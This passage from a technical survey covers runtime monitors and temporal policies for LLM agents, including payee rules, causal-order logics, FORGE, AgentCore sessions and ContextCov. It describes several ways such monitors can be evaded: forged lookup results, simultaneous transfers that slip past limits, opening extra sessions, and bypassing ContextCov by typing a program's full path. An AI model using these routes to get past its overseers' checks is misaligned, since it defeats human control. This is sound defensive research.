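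AgentDojo's recordings do contain some history beyond approvals, such as earlier transactions. Kekatos and colleagues used it for a more specific rule, which flags a payment only if the payee hasn't appeared in the account's earlier data:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall p\,(\mathit{transfer}(p) \to \mathsf{O}\,\mathit{known\_payee}(p))$$

On GPT-4o's banking runs, the more specific rule lowered the benign firing rate from 44.0% to 24.0% and detection from 79.2% to 70.0%, compared with the general payment rule alone. A similar rule for emails, which flags only recipients who don't appear in the user's directory, lowered the benign firing rate from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

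The GPT-4o banking result rests on only 25 harmless runs, where the number flagged fell from 11 to 6. Across all the models, the payee rule cleared 75 of 700 harmless runs, which is about 11 percentage points instead of 20. The improvement therefore seems real but smaller than the headline figure. (The researchers also report that no run changed in the other direction, but that was guaranteed, because the payee rule can fire only where the general rule does.)

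The rule still flags about a quarter of GPT-4o's harmless banking runs, probably because people sometimes pay someone new. Asking the user to confirm the payee seems better than refusing the payment.

### Facts from lookups the agent actually made

Untrusted text can corrupt the history a monitor relies on. The payee rule needs protection against this, because a monitor that accepts a false "known payee" will allow the payment the rule should stop.

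Kekatos and colleagues therefore accept a payee as known only if it appears in the answer to a lookup that the agent actually made:

$$\mathit{known\_payee}(p) \leftrightarrow \exists t\; \mathsf{O}\,(\mathit{lookup}(t) \wedge \mathsf{X}\,\mathit{result}(t,p))$$

Here $t$ identifies the lookup, and $\mathit{result}(t,p)$ means that this lookup returned payee $p$. Text that only looks like account data has no matching lookup, so it can't make a payee known. The operator $\mathsf{X}$ requires the result to come directly after the lookup. If an agent makes several lookups at once, the monitor should match results to lookups by $t$ rather than by position.

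The researchers tested both versions on manipulated runs. The original rule wrongly accepted up to 94% of the bank payments it had previously flagged, and the email rule up to 99% of recipients. With the lookup requirement, neither accepted any. Detection and benign firing stayed the same on the unmodified runs, so a test without an adversary would have shown no difference between the safe and unsafe versions.

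The protection depends on the lookup tool returning accurate results, so an attacker who controls the account service or can forge a matching lookup could still make a false payee appear known. Kekatos and colleagues propose three further conditions: a trusted contact must predate the session, an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee needs explicit confirmation. They couldn't test these because the benchmarks don't record the necessary information.

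### The record a monitor needs

The study ends with a proposal for what agent benchmarks should record. Each event would have twelve fields:

| Fields | Rules that need them |
|---|---|
| *tool*, *action* | all rules about types of action |
| *object*, *recipient* | rules about a particular commit, file or payee |
| *timestamp* | approvals that expire, limits on frequency |
| *actor*, *approval_id* | approvals that must come from someone other than the agent and cover this action |
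| *source*, *trust_domain* | facts that must come from a trusted lookup |
| *session_id* | rules that apply within one session |
| *state_before*, *state_after* | rules about changes, such as a server entering maintenance mode |

Most of this is easy to record, because the program around the agent already has the information when it runs a tool. The benchmarks in the study supply the tool and the action, and sometimes the object or recipient. They lack real timestamps, approval identifiers, sessions, states and trust domains.

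For a coding agent, the list is missing a field for whether a call succeeded, which the rule "never push after a failed build" depends on. It is also missing an identifier that connects a result to its call, which the lookup requirement needs. The receipts in *Epistemic Guard* include both, along with an error code and a fingerprint of the output. A test event should also name the tests that ran.

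Events that happen together need the same position in the log. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues point out that a single call can make several facts true at once, for instance by moving a file and opening a connection. If the log lists these as successive steps, any limit counted in steps runs out too early, and the monitor gives no warning of the error.

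## Parallel calls, several agents and separate sessions

The monitors described so far read a single sequence of events, in which each call finishes before the next one starts. But a model can request several tool calls at once, several agents can share a task, and a task can continue over several conversations. In these cases, it is less clear which events came "before" a call.

### Three transfers under one limit

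InfoQ recounts an example from AWS's announcement of Dogwood. An agent may transfer at most 5,000 dollars, and it requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars at the same moment. None has finished when the third request arrives. Suppose one version of the limit adds the proposed amount to the total of completed transfers, while another adds up all requests:

| Request | Completed transfers plus this one | All requests, including this one |
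|---|---|---|
| First | 2,000: allow | 2,000: allow |
| Second | 2,000: allow | 4,000: allow |
| Third | 2,000: allow | 6,000: refuse |

The version based on completed transfers lets the agent send 6,000 dollars. If the agent had waited for each transfer to finish, both versions would have blocked the third. A team that tests its rules one call at a time therefore won't find this mistake.

A drawback of counting requests is that a transfer the bank rejects still counts towards the limit until it leaves the time window. The owners could subtract failed transfers, but a transfer recorded as an error may still have gone through, so overcounting seems safer for a spending limit.

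Prerequisites need to be checked against responses, because a request to run tests doesn't show whether they passed. AWS therefore advises applications to wait for the earlier response before sending a call that depends on it. A reasonable rule of thumb is to count an action from its request if it uses up a limit or blocks another action, and from its response if it permits a later one. One of AWS's sample policies forbids two tools from running within two minutes of each other. It matches requests, so a request for either tool immediately blocks the other.

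### Checking and recording in one step

Counting requests works only if the monitor records each request before it checks the next one. Suppose a gateway runs two copies of its monitor to handle more traffic, and both use the same stored total, currently 2,000:

1. Copy A reads 2,000, adds the proposed 2,000 and allows the transfer.
2. Before A has saved the new total, copy B also reads 2,000 and allows another transfer of 2,000.
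3. A saves 4,000.
4. B saves 4,000.

The agent has now requested 6,000, but the stored total is 4,000, so the monitor would allow yet another transfer of 1,000.

To prevent this, checking and recording have to form one *atomic* step, which no other check can interrupt. The monitor can lock the total while it works, or it can save a new total only if the old one hasn't changed since the monitor read it. In the example, B would find 4,000 instead of 2,000, repeat its check and refuse the transfer.

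Ferrando proves that a blocking monitor prevents violations under several conditions, including that decisions and effects happen one after another. Concurrent calls need an atomic check and release, or a separate argument for the particular rule. An ordered log isn't enough, because it could list two requests in the right order even though neither check took the other request into account.

If the rule counts requests, the monitor needs the lock only while it checks and records each request, so the transfers can run in parallel. If the rule counts completed transfers, the monitor has to hold the lock until each transfer finishes, so the agent has to wait.

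### An edit while the tests run

Suppose two coding agents share a folder, and one edits while the other tests:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | the testing agent starts the test suite |
| 10:02 | the editing agent changes two files |
| 10:05 | the suite passes |
| 10:06 | an agent asks to deploy |

The stricter test rule, with $\neg\mathit{edit}\,\mathsf{S}\,\mathit{test\_pass}$, allows this deploy because no edit follows the pass. But the result may not cover the new code. If the suite loaded both files before 10:02, it tested the old version. If it loaded one before the edit and one after, it tested a mix of old and new code that was never a version of the project. A single agent can cause the same problem by requesting an edit and a test run in parallel.

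The owners could count a pass only if no edit has occurred since that test run *started*. A more reliable method is to test a fixed commit in a separate copy of the project and record the commit with the result. The earlier rule $\mathsf{G}\,\forall v\,(\mathit{deploy}(v) \to \mathsf{O}\,\mathit{test\_pass}(v))$ then blocks deployment of the edited code, because the pass was recorded for the commit before the edit.

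### Causal order

When agents run on different machines, their clocks may disagree and messages between them take time. The order of events in a combined log therefore doesn't show what information an agent had when it acted. *Causal order*, based on a relation that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described in 1978, depends only on connections between events. Event $e$ comes before event $f$ if:

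- the same agent produced both, and $e$ came first;
- $e$ is the sending of a message and $f$ is its arrival; or
- a chain of such steps leads from $e$ to $f$.

Two events are *concurrent* if neither comes before the other, whatever the clocks show. The *causal past* of a decision is the set of events that come before it, which are the only events that could have influenced it.

### Causal Past Logic

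Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, presents a rule language in which a decision may depend only on its causal past. It keeps "previously" and "since", which refer to the events of a single agent, and adds two expressions:

- $@B(\varphi)$ means that $\varphi$ is true at the latest event of agent $B$ in the causal past.
- $@B.x$ is the value of the variable $x$ at that event.

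Formally, if $E_B$ is the set of $B$'s events and $\le$ is causal order (with each event also counting as part of its own past), the latest event of $B$ for a decision $e$ is:

$$\mathrm{last}_B(e) = \max\{f \in E_B : f \le e\}$$

If no such event exists, $@B(\varphi)$ is false, and so is any comparison that uses $@B.x$.

Here is an invented example. A reviewing agent approves a commit, and a deploying agent may deploy it only under this rule:

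$$@\mathrm{Reviewer}(\mathit{status} = \mathit{approved}) \wedge @\mathrm{Reviewer}.\mathit{commit} = \mathit{commit}$$

The approval message takes two minutes to arrive:

| Time | Event | Reviewer's events in the deployer's causal past | Rule applied to the log | Causal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | the reviewer approves the commit and sends a message | 0 | | |
| 10:01 | the deployer decides | 0 | allow | refuse |
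| 10:02 | the message arrives | 2 | | |
| 10:03 | the deployer decides again | 2 | allow | allow |

At 10:01, the log already contains the approval, so the rule $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{deploy} \to \mathsf{O}\,\mathit{approve})$ allows the deploy. But the deployer couldn't have known about the approval, because its input would have been the same if the reviewer had rejected the commit. Checking the log is enough if the owners only want someone to have approved the commit, but the approval message must reach the deployer before it deploys if it has to follow the approval's contents, such as "test server only".

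Bollig's example has the opposite problem. A test agent reports a pass to an agent that merges code. A later check fails, but the merging agent decides before the message about the failure arrives. The causal rule allows the merge, while a monitor that reads a log ordered by sending time would block it. Allowing the merge is correct given the information the merging agent has. But if a central log already contains the failure, ignoring it seems unwise. It may be better to require that approvals have reached the deciding agent, and to apply bans as soon as any monitor has recorded the reason for them.

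The merge rule requires a pass with no later failure or new test round:

$$@\mathrm{TestRunner}((\mathit{status} \neq \mathit{failed} \wedge \mathit{status} \neq \mathit{pending})\,\mathsf{S}\,\mathit{status} = \mathit{passed})$$

The test agent sets its status to "pending" when it starts on a new version, so an old pass can't count for the new code. A rule that only required the absence of a failure would be too weak, because $\neg@\mathrm{TestRunner}(\mathit{status} = \mathit{failed})$ is also true when the merging agent has received nothing.

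Each agent's monitor keeps a *vector clock*, which counts the events of every agent in its causal past. It also stores the latest known values of the rule's parts and variables for each agent. Every message carries a copy of this information, and the receiver's monitor adopts any entries newer than its own. In the invented example, the message at 10:02 carries a count of two for the reviewer (the approval and the sending of the message), so the deployer's monitor replaces its empty entry with "approved". The counts also prevent an old message that arrives late from overwriting newer information.

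Bollig proves that the monitor computes exactly the value that the definition gives for every rule at every event, and the proof checker Lean has checked the proof. The Lean proof covers the algorithm but not the running program's data tables. The program is part of ZipperGen, a Python framework that derives each agent's part from a single workflow that a programmer writes for all the agents.

With four agents, the merge rule took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, excluding the time to encode and send messages, and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. With 16 conditions in a rule, the extra data grew from 1.1 kilobytes for two agents to 17 kilobytes for 32. Bollig also had a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra write workflows with such rules from short descriptions, and all six attempts ended with a correct rule. In one attempt, the coding agent first put "since" outside the $@$ operator,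 which applied it to the wrong agent's history, but its own tests revealed the error.

None of this measures how often the rules prevent mistakes in real work. The method also requires every message to carry the extra data and the programmer to set the decision points in advance.

### FORGE's graph of dependencies

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses causal order for agents that choose their own steps. Its system, FORGE, records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with an edge from each event to any later event that may depend on it. A model's output depends on every message in its input, and a message between two agents connects their histories. Before a call runs, FORGE follows the edges backwards to find everything that may have influenced it.

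The rules are in Datalog, a database language that derives new facts from known ones. In the following example, ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The definition of *Tainted* refers to itself, so the label spreads through any number of messages and agents. Similar rules spread *HasSecret*. FORGE therefore blocks an email to an outsider if it depends on both untrusted input and secret data, even if one agent read the documents and another tries to send the email.

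Palumbo and colleagues wrote a rule for a coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor that requires every edit to be followed by a passing security scan before the agent can push. The scan must depend on the edit, so a scan run before the edit doesn't count. In a demonstration, the agent wrote a search function that was vulnerable to database attacks, and FORGE blocked the push. The required scan found the vulnerability, and the agent fixed it, scanned again and pushed.

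Palumbo and colleagues call extra edges in the graph conservative because they may cause more blocking. That holds for the email rule, but in the scan rule an edge permits an action. A model's output is treated as depending on its whole input, so any scan the agent requests after an edit counts as covering that edit, even if the scan examined a different folder. The rule should also check which version the scanner examined.

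FORGE can run several copies of its rule engine, and each waits for a call's full causal past before deciding on that call. This doesn't solve the problem of the three transfers, because simultaneous transfers don't influence one another and so none is in another's causal past. Bollig's logic has the same limitation. A spending limit shared by several agents still needs one total that a monitor checks and updates atomically.

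The multi-agent experiment used MALADE, a system whose agents look for links between types of drug and health outcomes. An agent needed approval before it could query the US Food and Drug Administration's drug labels. In 15 runs without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries. With FORGE, no unapproved queries went through. All 15 answers were correct in both settings. FORGE raised the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the average cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. It refused 40 queries because each delegation to the agent that queries the labels started a new session, which needed a new approval. The agent then obtained the approval and tried again.

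In single-agent tests, FORGE's effect on task completion depended heavily on the rules. Across three models on τ²-bench, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline domain and from 86.3% to 87.4% in the retail domain. On AgentDojo, FORGE reduced successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 83.7% to 62.5%.

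### Where a history begins and ends

AgentCore Policy keeps a separate history for each *policy session*. According to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, the calling application chooses a session identifier and sends it with its requests. The first request creates the session, which ends after 24 hours without activity. The gateway also ties the session to the caller's authenticated identity, so two users who send the same session identifier have separate histories unless the gateway doesn't authenticate callers, in which case they share one.

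AWS recommends a new session for each conversation. The choice affects permissions and limits differently:

| New session for each | "No deploy before tests" | Limit on transfers |
|---|---|---|
| request | blocks every deploy | counts only the current transfer |
| task | requires tests in every task | starts again with every task |
| conversation | requires tests in every conversation | starts again with every conversation |
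| user | accepts tests from any of the user's conversations | covers all the user's conversations |

As with time windows, it is safe to lose the record of an approval, but not of a ban or a total. Ideally, bans would apply more widely than approvals. But AgentCore uses one session identifier per request, so all temporal rules share the same scope.

Subagents raise the same problem. Suppose an agent reads confidential data and asks a subagent to send an email. If the subagent starts with an empty history, a rule against sending email after reading confidential data doesn't stop it. If it shares the main agent's history, it may be able to use approvals meant only for the main agent. FORGE can treat approvals and restrictions differently. Its approval rule for drug labels applied to one session, while the *Tainted* label follows information between agents.

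AgentCore keeps the same session when an agent running on AWS's own service calls tools through the gateway. A signed token carries the session identifier and the original caller's identity, so an agent in between can't change them. This works only within one AWS account and region, and any outside components in the chain have to forward the token themselves.

A task that resumes under the same identifier continues its old history. The session expires after more than 24 hours idle, but this doesn't affect the rules because their windows cover at most the last 24 hours. If the application uses a new identifier, the history is empty even after a five-minute break.

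### Changing a rule during a session

When someone adds or updates a temporal policy, AgentCore ends all active sessions on that policy engine. The next request with an old session identifier fails, and the application has to start a new session with an empty history. According to AWS, sessions end because the recorded history no longer matches the current rules.

This avoids decisions based on inconsistent data, but an agent in the middle of a task loses its approvals and test results. An agent that has spent 4,000 of its 5,000 dollars can spend the full 5,000 again, even if the change concerned an unrelated rule. Teams can first run a new policy in a mode that only logs its decisions, and should probably start enforcing it when few agents are working.

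Another approach would be to keep the log and replay it through the new rule, but this works only if the log contains everything the rule needs. For example, if a new rule requires approvals from two different managers, the old log must show who gave each one. Ferrando warns against a similar reset, restarting the monitor after each refused call, because it can erase approvals or withdrawals of approval that later decisions depend on.

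### Limits that last for days

AWS states that a per-session limit isn't a security control against callers who choose their own session identifiers. A caller who opens two sessions can make six transfers under a limit of three. Application code that the agent can't change should therefore set the identifier.

AWS suggests using one lasting identifier per user for limits that cover several conversations in a day. An approval from one conversation can then count in another, so the rule should compare details such as the payee and amount. Weekly and monthly limits don't fit into a 24-hour window, so another system has to keep the total. The payment service, for example, can check and update it atomically for every agent and session. This would also stop the third of the simultaneous transfers.

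### When the model's context is shortened

A language model can process only so much text at once, so the program around a long-running agent often replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. The summary may leave out a failed build or a manager's withdrawal of approval. A monitor stores its state outside the model, so it still blocks the push. The monitor should give the reason when it refuses, because that reason may no longer be in the model's context.

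The monitor also has to keep its state when it restarts. If it stored that state only in working memory, it would start again with an empty history. FORGE saves its graph to permanent storage whenever it records an event.

Sometimes an agent carries information into another session without the history of how it learned it. OpenClaw, a framework for personal agents, keeps a separate transcript for each person who contacts the agent, but all sessions share one memory. Details from a private conversation about the user's health can therefore reappear when the user's manager asks about a meeting. The history of the manager's session contains no record of the agent learning those details.

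Palumbo and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the agent into four, each with its own memory, and checking every exchange between them with FORGE. In their example, the first reply to the manager mentioned doctor's appointments and a family dinner. FORGE rejected it, and the second reply said only when the user was busy or free. Since a language model checked these replies for private details, a carefully worded reply could still reveal some.

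## Turning written instructions into formal rules

The monitors described so far start from a formal rule, but the people responsible for an agent usually start from a sentence in an instruction file or policy document. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public code repositories with an instruction file for agents. A typical instruction is "run tests before committing". Someone has to turn it into a formula before a monitor can apply it, and a mistake at this stage affects every later verdict.

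### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose the line appears under the headings "Backend" and "Testing". The translation has five steps:

1. Find the rule among the explanations and advice around it.
2. Settle its scope. Here the headings suggest that it applies only to the backend.
3. Decide which recorded events correspond to "run tests" and "committing".
4. Write the formula.
5. Try the formula on short traces with known answers.

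Writing the formula is often the easy part. The scope and the events raise questions that only the rule's author can answer:

- Which actions count as committing? `git commit` creates a commit, but so does a merge.
- Does the agent have to run the whole backend suite, or only the tests for the files it changed?
- Do the tests have to pass, and does a later edit cancel the pass? (These are the same choices as for "run tests before deploying".)
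- Does a pass from yesterday's session still count?
- Are there exceptions? Developers sometimes commit a failing test on purpose, to record a bug before they fix it.

If the author wants the whole backend suite to pass after the last backend edit, the formula is:

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{commit\_backend} \to (\neg\mathit{edit\_backend}\,\mathsf{S}\,\mathit{pass\_backend}))$$

The traces *edit, pass, commit* and *edit, commit* test the basic idea. A trace in which the agent edits only documentation between the pass and the commit is more useful, because it shows whether the formula mistakenly counts every edit.

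An agent can also commit a combination of changes that was never tested, because Git commits only the changes that the agent has selected, while the tests normally run on every file in the working folder. For example, the formula allows an agent to change ten files, pass the tests and commit two of them. The rule for deploys avoided this problem by comparing commit identifiers, but here the commit doesn't exist until after the check. The monitor would have to compare a fingerprint of the selected files with a fingerprint of the files that the tests used.

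### How ContextCov turns instruction files into checks

ContextCov automates most of these steps for coding agents. It first splits an instruction file into items and records the headings above each one. A language model then rewrites each item so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes an instruction to use pytest for backend tests, so the rule doesn't apply to the whole project.

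Next, a language model assigns each rule to one of four groups:

| Group | Example | Form of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Process | never use `npm run compile` | a program that inspects a command before it runs |
| Source code | prefer arrow functions | a search for patterns in the code |
| Architecture, decidable by program | files in this folder must go in one of four subfolders | a test of file paths or of imports between modules |
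| Architecture, needs judgement | don't use another component's storage keys | a language model that issues warnings |

A coding agent writes the checks for the first three groups and tests them on the repository. Developers can read and edit the checks before use.

ContextCov intercepts commands by changing which program the shell finds first. When an agent types `npm`, the shell searches a list of folders and runs the first program with that name. ContextCov puts its own folder at the front of the list, with a small substitute program for each command it monitors. The substitute runs the checks and, if they pass, starts the real program with the same arguments. If a check fails, the substitute prints the broken rule and exits with an error. An agent can bypass the substitute by typing the program's full path, so this method works better against careless agents than hostile ones. Sharma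 likewise presents ContextCov as a guardrail for well-intentioned agents.

Ambiguous rules are interpreted strictly. For example, "Use pnpm" blocks the competing tools npm, yarn and bun everywhere, even if the author meant the rule for only one folder. Sharma argues that developers will notice a wrong refusal and clarify the file, but won't notice a missed violation.

The experiments covered 12 Python projects. Since these had no instruction files for agents, a language model wrote them from the projects' existing documentation and settings. ContextCov produced 788 checks, and 780 of the 781 written in Python had no syntax errors. Sharma then ran the checks on the projects' existing code and had people examine 384 of the 5,435 reported violations. About 83% were real. This figure doesn't account for rules that the extraction missed. It also gives little evidence about the process checks,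 which examine commands, because the sample came from stored code.

When an agent worked on 300 coding tasks with ContextCov's feedback, 88.3% of its final patches passed all the checks, compared with 67.0% when it had only the instruction file. The share of tasks solved rose from 53.0% to 57.3%. The compliance figures come from ContextCov's own checks, so if ContextCov misread a rule, a patch that followed the misreading still counted as complying with that rule.

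### How many of ContextCov's rules depend on history

Of the 788 checks, 296 are process checks. Sharma doesn't say how many depend on earlier events, but the design makes the number small because a process check receives only the current command, its arguments and the shell's environment settings. It can use history only if it finds evidence elsewhere, such as a test report on disk.

Real instruction files do contain ordering rules. Sharma reproduces part of the file for Microsoft's VS Code editor, which has these three rules close together:

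- Before starting a script, look for errors in the build task's output.
- Don't test code that fails to compile.
- Never use `npm run compile`.

Only the last rule is stateless, and it is the one for which Sharma shows a working check. The rule about the build output is a precedence rule, and the rule about tests depends on the latest compilation. If ContextCov checked only the current command, it would have to block every test run or allow every one. To enforce such rules, it would need to record earlier commands and their results, as the pair of hooks for "never push after a failed build" does.

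### How accurately language models translate rules

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measures the steps of translation separately. Its benchmark, VLTL-Bench, first replaces the concrete phrases in a sentence with placeholders, so "You have an apple until you eat it" becomes "prop1 until prop2". A model then turns this into a formula. In a separate step, called *grounding*, a model binds each placeholder to a named condition in a particular setting. The three settings are a search-and-rescue robot, traffic lights and a warehouse.

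| Best result | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula correct, given correct placeholders | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Single phrase bound correctly | 82.3% | 69.5% | 34.4% |
| All phrases in a sentence bound correctly | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
| Whole translation | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

The perfect scores came from a small model trained for the task, on sentences built from only 43 patterns. The weak step was binding, which connects phrases in a sentence to formal conditions. For example, the model had to connect "glass for alcoholic beverage" in a warehouse sentence with the condition *search(wine_glass)*.

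The scores in the last row are probably too high. A correct translation needs every phrase bound to the right meaning, which at most 13.0% of the warehouse translations had, yet 46.2% passed. The scores nearly match the share of formulas that accepted one good example trace and rejected one bad one, so they seem to measure that. Two traces are too few to test a rule, and a wrong formula can pass by luck. Suppose a rule requires that at every moment the robot deliver, wait or search for a wine glass. If the robot only waits in the good trace, the formula can still pass when "wine glass" has become "cup".

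The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1-mini, and current models would probably do much better. An agent's tools also have names and descriptions, which makes binding easier than in the warehouse. But a better model still can't determine whether the person who wrote "run tests" meant the whole suite.

Kamath and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, translate the retail policy of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, into Agent-C's rule language. With these rules, an agent based on Qwen3-8B complied with the policy in every run and completed 42.11% of tasks, the same results as with handwritten rules. The two sets of rules differed because Claude added checks that the handwritten set already covered in its rules for other tools.

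This is encouraging, but the test covered one policy and only ordinary customers. Claude could have left out a rule without changing the scores if ordinary customers never gave the agent a reason to break it. Kamath and colleagues' tasks with hostile customers would have been a harder test.

Xiao and colleagues restrict the model's role further in ContrAgent. The model writes a formula with placeholders, and an ordinary program binds each one to a test from a fixed list, such as "this tool was called" or "this argument matches a pattern". ContrAgent then translates the formula back into English for a person to review. The reviewer can catch a misunderstanding this way if they know what the rule was for and the English translation is accurate.

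### AWS's translator for Dogwood

AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercial tool for the same job. The user supplies a policy document and a list of the agent's tools with their inputs and outputs. The tool then works in four steps:

1. It splits the document into rules that each concern particular tools.
2. It sets aside rules that Dogwood can't express.
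3. A language model translates the remaining rules.
4. A compiler checks the syntax and the names. If it finds an error, the model tries again with the error message, up to a fixed number of times.

The user receives each policy next to the sentence it came from, along with the rejected sentences. AWS gives examples of rules the tool should reject. "Act in the customer's best financial interest" doesn't specify an action. "Redact a Social Security number before storing the note" would require changing the call, but the engine can only allow or deny it. Dogwood also has no test for weekends or bank holidays, and it can't add up one customer's transfers across several sessions. Step 2 matters because a model forced to translate such a rule may produce a valid policy with a different meaning.

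One of the worked examples limits an agent's transfers to a total of $50,000 in any 12 hours. The English rule doesn't state whether failed transfers count, and the tool counted every attempt. AWS advises authors to state in the document whether they mean the attempt or the outcome, how long the time window is, whose actions the rule counts, and whether a limit of three allows a third action. Units can also cause errors. A limit of $2,500 becomes the condition `amount <= 2500`, so if the refund tool counts in cents, the agent can refund at most $25.

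AWS doesn't publish an accuracy figure for the tool. It warns that validation can't confirm that a policy means what its author intended, and it leaves that judgement to the document's owner.

### Valid policies with the wrong meaning

Experts make such mistakes as well. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) is a tutorial about an agent that trades shares for a bank's customers. One requirement is that the agent loses the right to trade after 15 minutes without contact with a human adviser. The published policy, with shortened names, is:

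```
permit (principal, action in [Trade, Rebalance], resource)
unless temporal {
  formerly within 15m InteractAdvisor::response{
    eventResource: resource }
};
```

This rule does the opposite, because it permits trades unless the adviser was in contact during the last 15 minutes. Changing `permit` to `forbid` would fix it. A syntax check cannot find the error, because both versions are valid syntax.

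Several other policies in the tutorial don't match their descriptions:

| Requirement | What the policy checks |
|---|---|
| the portfolio must be one that the client's profile lists | that the agent looked up the same profile earlier, with no check of the portfolio |
| a market price at most one minute old | a price at most 30 seconds old |
| no more than $60,000 of trades in a session | the total of a *cost* field in requests for market prices, not in trades |

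The policies also fail to work together. Most are separate permits for the same trading tool, and the engine needs only one matching permit to allow a trade. The policy on large trades permits any trade below $25,000, so a small trade can go through even if there is no recent price or the trade would exceed the $60,000 limit. By the convention in AWS's own authoring guide, limits should be written as forbid rules.

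Testing a few example traces would have exposed most of these errors. The tutorial lists expected results, including that the engine should allow a trade three minutes after contact with the adviser. With the published policy alone, the engine would have refused that trade.

### Rules that never apply and actions that can never happen

Some rules are wrong because they have no effect. Suppose an agent has a typed tool called *commit*, but always commits through the shell. The rule $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{commit} \to \mathsf{O}\,\mathit{test\_pass})$ is then *vacuously* true in every run, because its left side is never true. A compiler accepts the rule because the tool exists, and a report shows 100% compliance. To find such rules, a team can count how often the left side was true in old logs. If it was never true in 500 runs that ended with new commits, the rule probably names the wrong event.

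Other rules block an action completely. One person writes that tests must pass before every commit. Another, annoyed by slow laptops, forbids agents to run the test suite. Both rules are clear, but together they forbid all commits:

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{commit} \to \mathsf{O}\,\mathit{test\_pass}) \ \wedge\ \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{test\_pass} \ \text{ implies }\ \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{commit}$$

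An agent that does nothing satisfies both rules, so checking whether any trace satisfies them doesn't reveal the problem. The check has to include the action that the owners want to remain possible, by testing whether any trace satisfies $\Phi \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{commit}$, where $\Phi$ is the whole set of rules.

### A deadlock between two sensible rules

In a less obvious case, each rule forbids what the other requires. One rule allows a commit only if tests have passed since the last edit. The other allows tests only on committed code, so that every result belongs to a fixed version:

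$$\varphi_1 = \mathsf{G}(\mathit{commit} \to (\neg\mathit{edit}\,\mathsf{S}\,\mathit{test}))$$

$$\varphi_2 = \mathsf{G}(\mathit{test} \to \neg(\neg\mathit{commit}\,\mathsf{S}\,\mathit{edit}))$$

To keep the example small, assume that every test passes. The automaton for $\varphi_1$ tracks whether the code is tested, and the automaton for $\varphi_2$ tracks whether it has uncommitted edits. Running them side by side gives one combined automaton, whose states are pairs. A program builds it by starting from the initial pair and following every permitted event:

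| Combined state | *edit* | *test* | *commit* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. untested, no uncommitted edits (start) | go to 3 | go to 2 | refused |
| 2. tested, no uncommitted edits | go to 3 | stay in 2 | stay in 2 |
| 3. untested, uncommitted edits | stay in 3 | refused | refused |

After the first edit, the agent is in state 3 and can never leave it. It can't commit before testing or test before committing, so it can only keep editing. Either automaton alone would let it do both, since *edit, test, commit* satisfies $\varphi_1$ and *edit, commit, test* satisfies $\varphi_2$.

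Here even the check with $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{commit}$ passes, because the agent can test the original code and make an empty commit. The owners have to describe useful work as an edit that the agent later commits: $\mathsf{F}(\mathit{edit} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{commit})$. No trace satisfies this formula together with both rules.

During a run, neither monitor would report a broken rule, because both block the calls before a rule is broken. The agent would keep receiving contradictory advice, "run the tests first" and "commit first", until it gave up. The owners could resolve the deadlock by allowing untested commits but requiring the commit to pass the tests before a push.

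### What automated analysis can find

For stateless rules, good tools exist. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains how a program converts Cedar policies into mathematical formulas and looks for errors:

- *A policy that can't apply.* It requires the customer to have both gold and platinum status, because someone wrote "and" instead of "or".
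- *A policy that always applies.* It requires an order of at least 100 items or fewer than 100.
- *A permit with no effect.* Gold customers may get refunds below $100, but another rule forbids them all refunds below $500.

The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a discount excludes limited-edition products, and an update adds "and more than 200 items" to the exclusion. The update loosens the policy, though it looks stricter, because an order of 73 limited-edition products now gets the discount. AWS uses the same analysis to correct language models that translate English into Cedar.

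InfoQ reports that Dogwood's temporal conditions don't support this analysis. The compiler still checks syntax and names, but it doesn't detect conditions that can never be true or policies that block each other. Detecting these is difficult because first-order temporal logic is so expressive that no program can decide, for every set of rules, whether some trace satisfies them all. A team can still check a simplified version of its rules, for instance one with a single account and no time limits, by hand or with an LTLf tool. The deadlock above would show up in such a version.

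ContrAgent keeps more of the analysis because its formulas have no variables. It treats a comparison such as "at most five calls" as a simple proposition, and adds that this excludes "more than seven calls". When it finds that a group of contracts can't hold together, it also checks their assumptions. It reports no conflict if the assumptions contradict each other, because the contracts then never apply at the same time. But its standard check only tests whether some run satisfies all the contracts, so the two commit rules would pass unless the owners added the useful work as a requirement.

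### Trial runs and old traces

Analysis finds contradictions in the rules, but someone still has to check how the rules affect real work. AWS's documentation describes two modes for its policy engine: *ENFORCE* blocks calls, and *LOG_ONLY* records decisions without acting on them. According to AWS's trading tutorial, a team can also set the mode for a single policy. This is better on a live system because switching the whole engine to *LOG_ONLY* also turns off the existing protection.

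In each run, a log-only trial reliably shows only the first call that the policy would have blocked, because refusing that call could have changed the rest of the run.

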